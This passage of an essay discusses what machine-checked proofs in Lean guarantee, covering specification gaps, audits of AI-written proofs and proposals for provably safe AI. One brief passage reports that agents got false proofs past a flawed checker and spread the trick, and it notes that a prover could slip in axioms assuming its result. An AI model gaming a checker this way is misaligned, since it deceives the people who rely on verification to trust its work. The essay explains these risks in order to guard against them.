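| 2·(n + 1) + n·(n + 1) | Assumption that the statement holds for n |
| (2 + n)·(n + 1) | Collecting the common factor |
| (n + 1)·(n + 2) | Order doesn't matter in sums and products |

The last line is the right-hand side of the statement with n + 1 in place of n, so the proof is complete. These few lines prove the statement for infinitely many numbers. If the prover had written n·n instead of n·(n + 1) in the fourth line, that line wouldn't have matched the assumption, and the kernel would have rejected the proof.

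The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that proofs therefore suit language models well, because nonsense does no harm if the kernel rejects it and the model has to try again. The prover can be opaque, or even dishonest, without making the theorem less certain.

### What people still have to trust

Most of the trouble with a machine-checked proof comes from the statement it proves. Suppose a hospital wants a guarantee about the drip formula, 3x/(8 − x), which gives the drug level at drip rate x, and an AI proves that the level never exceeds 21 at any rate. The formula gives 237 at a rate of 7.9, but the AI wrote the statement for whole numbers. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero, and so does dividing by zero. The highest level is therefore 21, at a rate of 7,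 and every rate from 8 upwards gives a level of zero. Mathematicians who use Lean know these conventions, but a doctor who saw only the words "verified in Lean" might set the drip to 9, where the drug would accumulate without limit.

This is the specification gap, the difference between what people want to know and what the formal statement expresses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, warns readers to test AI-written Lean code before they rely on it. In a passage quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), the post reports that 290 of the theorems OpenAI released in October came with Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers argues for Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in the Lean code is only the paper's Corollary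 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the full conjecture, but a reader could easily have assumed that it did.

OpenAI withdrew three papers in the same release over a sign error. Xena notes that none of them came with Lean code, and Lean's kernel would have caught the mistake.

The Riemann proof is well protected against the specification gap. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof, so Claude and Alpöge could not adjust the statement to suit their argument. Scientists get similar protection when they register a test before they see the data.

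A small detail can decide whether a statement is true. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains it with two formulas, the permanent and the determinant. Each way of picking one number from every row of a square table, without using any column twice, gives a product of the picked numbers. The permanent is the sum of all these products, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of them. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. People know fast ways to compute the determinant, but the work needed for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. The theorem means that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent of ordinary numbers.

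Anthropic's paper is titled "VP ≠ VNP over every field", according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In some fields 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus signs mean the same thing and the permanent equals the determinant. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) points out that a proof for those fields needs a different polynomial. So a formal statement that the permanent is hard over every field would be false, while one about ordinary numbers alone would cover less than the paper's title. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, so a person has to compare them.

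A second proof helps a little with this. Anthropic's Lean version has about 73,000 lines and OpenAI's about 440,000, and *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the arguments share some ideas but differ at key points. If the companies also wrote their formal statements separately, the same mistake is less likely to appear in both, just as a second laboratory is unlikely to repeat an error caused by the first one's faulty instrument.

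### Auditing a formal statement

Outsiders can also test a statement directly, as they did with Anthropic's answer to the invariant subspace problem, released on 2 December 2026. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional separable Hilbert space, where lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary geometry, must map some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that has no such subspace.

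*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how auditors unfolded every definition in the formal statement and confirmed that it concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples on Banach spaces, a wider class, in the 1980s, so a proof about those would not have been new.

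The auditors then deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed and reran the proof. Lean rejected it, as it should have, since the altered statement is false. For any nonzero point x, the finite linear combinations of x, T(x), T(T(x)) and so on form a smaller subspace that the operator T maps into itself, though it need not be closed. If Lean had accepted the proof, there would have been an error in the definitions or the checker.

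Every proof rests on axioms, which Lean's kernel accepts without proof, so a careless or dishonest prover could add an axiom that assumes the result. The auditors therefore traced all 55,855 items the theorem depends on, and the only axioms among them were Lean's three standard ones.

The kernel can be faulty too. Xena mentions a soundness bug in Lean, a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false, and de Moura published a post-mortem of it in August 2026. AI systems may find such faults faster than people do if developers reward them for accepted proofs. Some of Google DeepMind's agents got false proofs past a flawed checker and copied the trick from each other. The auditors ran Claude's proof through three checkers written in different programming languages. They also withheld a necessary axiom from one checker to make sure that it would reject the proof, and it did. Rerunning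 the check on another computer gives similar protection against faulty hardware. All the checkers might still implement Lean's rules incorrectly in the same way, but that error would also have to help this particular proof pass.

### What a software proof guarantees

People can prove theorems about programs as well as about numbers, but this has cost too much for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, or about 435 lines of code per person-year. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) reports that the proofs for CompCert, a program that translates C code into processor instructions, are eight times as long as the program itself.

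AI has made proofs easier to write. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes how Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make proofs about software common too.

A machine-checked proof covers only what its statement describes. Suppose someone proves that single-threaded test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input of up to 100 bytes. The guarantee covers more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs, of which ordinary testing could never try more than a tiny fraction. But it does not cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, wrong answers that cause no crash, or the other programs that customers will build from the library.

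The seL4 proof is stronger because it establishes that the code does what its specification requires. Two pieces of "verified" software can therefore have very different guarantees.

Verified software does fail in practice, usually where it interacts with something unverified. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three verified systems that run across several computers. All 16 came from false assumptions, mostly about the code or tools around the verified part.

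### What data can't prove

No test can confirm an empirical law with the finality of the kernel's check on a proof. Newton's law of gravity had passed tests for more than 150 years when Urbain Le Verrier found, in 1859, that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the law predicted. The discrepancy is 43 seconds of arc a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and general relativity explained it in 1915. Even careful tests had missed the law's errors, which are too small to notice except where gravity is strong or measurements are very precise.

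Newton also proved that a planet attracted only by an inverse-square force can follow an ellipse. The theorem still holds for any such force, even though real gravity turned out not to follow an inverse-square law exactly.

Different laws can also fit the same data equally well, as the cosmologists found when they searched for expansion formulas. Two valid proofs can't reach opposite conclusions unless the axioms contradict each other. In 2023 Per Enflo and Charles Neville each posted an argument that every bounded operator on a separable Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace. Claude's counterexample settled the matter without an experiment. It contradicts both arguments, so Go Check Yourself concludes that they can be correct only if Lean's rules or its library's definitions are unsound.

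| | Machine-checked proof | Empirical theory |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | Every step from the axioms to the formal statement | Whether predictions match measurements in the conditions tested |
| By whom | Programs that anyone can rerun, plus people who read the statement and definitions | Laboratories, ideally with their own instruments and data |
| At what cost | 20 person-years for seL4; 11 days for Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem; an auditor's PC to recheck the invariant subspace proof | New measurements for every new range of conditions |
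| What can still be wrong | The statement, the definitions, the axioms, the checker or the computer | The form of the law, its constants, the measurements, or its use in new conditions |
| What would overturn it | A fault in the checker or a contradiction in the axioms; a wrong statement leaves the proof valid but useless for its purpose | A reliable measurement that contradicts it where it is supposed to hold |

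A machine-checked proof helps oversight mainly by reducing how much people have to read. The Lean files for the invariant subspace problem run to 3,753 lines, but an auditor can concentrate on the statement and its definitions. An empirical equation is also short, but an expert can't tell from reading it alone whether it will hold next year.

### The medallists' objection

Readers usually learn something from an equation, but they are less certain to learn from a machine's proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration Tao (2026) posted that September, 25 Fields Medal winners accept that AI can now solve major problems. But they write that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of progress because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians then simplified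 and taught to students. The medallists fear that AI will mass-produce verdicts of "true" or "false" without those ideas. The declaration appeared in the same week that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, according to Howlett (2026) in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*.

The objection also has a practical side. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. This applies to specifications. The hospital with the faulty drip guarantee needed someone who understood both Lean's whole numbers and the enzyme, and no checker could have provided that understanding.

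Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the objection to look weaker over time. In a reply published in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Nguyen points out that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that interpreting what an AI produces may take "a village of mathematicians", as interpreting human work sometimes does.

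Efforts to explain these proofs have had mixed results so far. Within days of the invariant subspace result, the mathematician Cătălin Badea published a step-by-step explanation of Claude's construction. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has written an outline of the Riemann proof, which is still some way from an explanation. Sutherland's confidence in that proof is warranted in the sense that it depends on checks the proof could have failed, but it involves no understanding of the proof. By contrast, the monsoon equation fits on one line and a forecaster can see what drives the rain in it, but no amount of checking will make it certain.

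### Proving safety relative to a model

Some researchers want to use an explicit theory of the world as a premise in a proof that an AI is safe. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose that computers run powerful AI only if it comes with a proof that it meets formal requirements. Their main reason is that even an AI far more capable than people cannot prove a false theorem, and people can check its proofs with a simple program. They also suggest extracting what a neural network has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code, which would be much easier to verify than the network.

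David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark, Omohundro and Bengio, set out a more general framework with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can audit.

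Suppose an AI controls the drip, and the specification is that the settled drug level must never exceed 20. If the world model is x²/5, a short proof shows that any rate up to 10 is safe. If it is the enzyme theory's 3x/(8 − x), the limit is about 6.95. Both formulas fit the hospital's records, which stop at a rate of 5. A controller with a valid proof based on x²/5 could choose a rate of 9, which would poison the patient if the enzyme theory is right.

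In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, and hold for the world only as far as the symbols describe it correctly. Engineers can model bridges and aircraft accurately enough for this, but the threats that worry people most, such as engineered viruses, involve systems like the human body, which nobody can model that well.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the model, and offer several ways to limit the harm from a wrong one. The model can include uncertainty, so the controller might have to be safe under both drip formulas, which would keep the rate below 6.95. The model needs to be accurate only for the system's intended use, so a drip controller's model needs no theory of viruses. Because the model is explicit, experts can inspect and debate it. The system can also compare the model's predictions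 with measurements while it runs. At a rate of 6, x²/5 predicts a level of 7.2 and the enzyme formula predicts 9. A reading near 9 would show that x²/5 was wrong, and the controller could fall back to a low rate that doctors already know to be safe.

These answers work well for the drip, where the formulas' predictions diverge gradually and the patient's blood tests reveal a problem early. They are weaker where the first sign of a bad model is the harm itself, or where none of the models considered contains the right theory. The specification is also harder to write in such cases, because nobody has a formula for "do not harm people" comparable to "the level must not exceed 20".

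In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million publicly funded programme led by Dalrymple, to develop the idea. AI has since transformed one of the three parts, as the proofs of 2026 show, and a shortage of people who can write proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle. But those proofs concern mathematics, where people can define everything exactly. Nobody seems to have published a comparable proof that a general-purpose AI will not harm people in the real world.

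Bengio's work has moved towards a different kind of guarantee, a bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. This bound does not require a proof for each action, but it too gives no protection against mistakes caused by gaps in the data.
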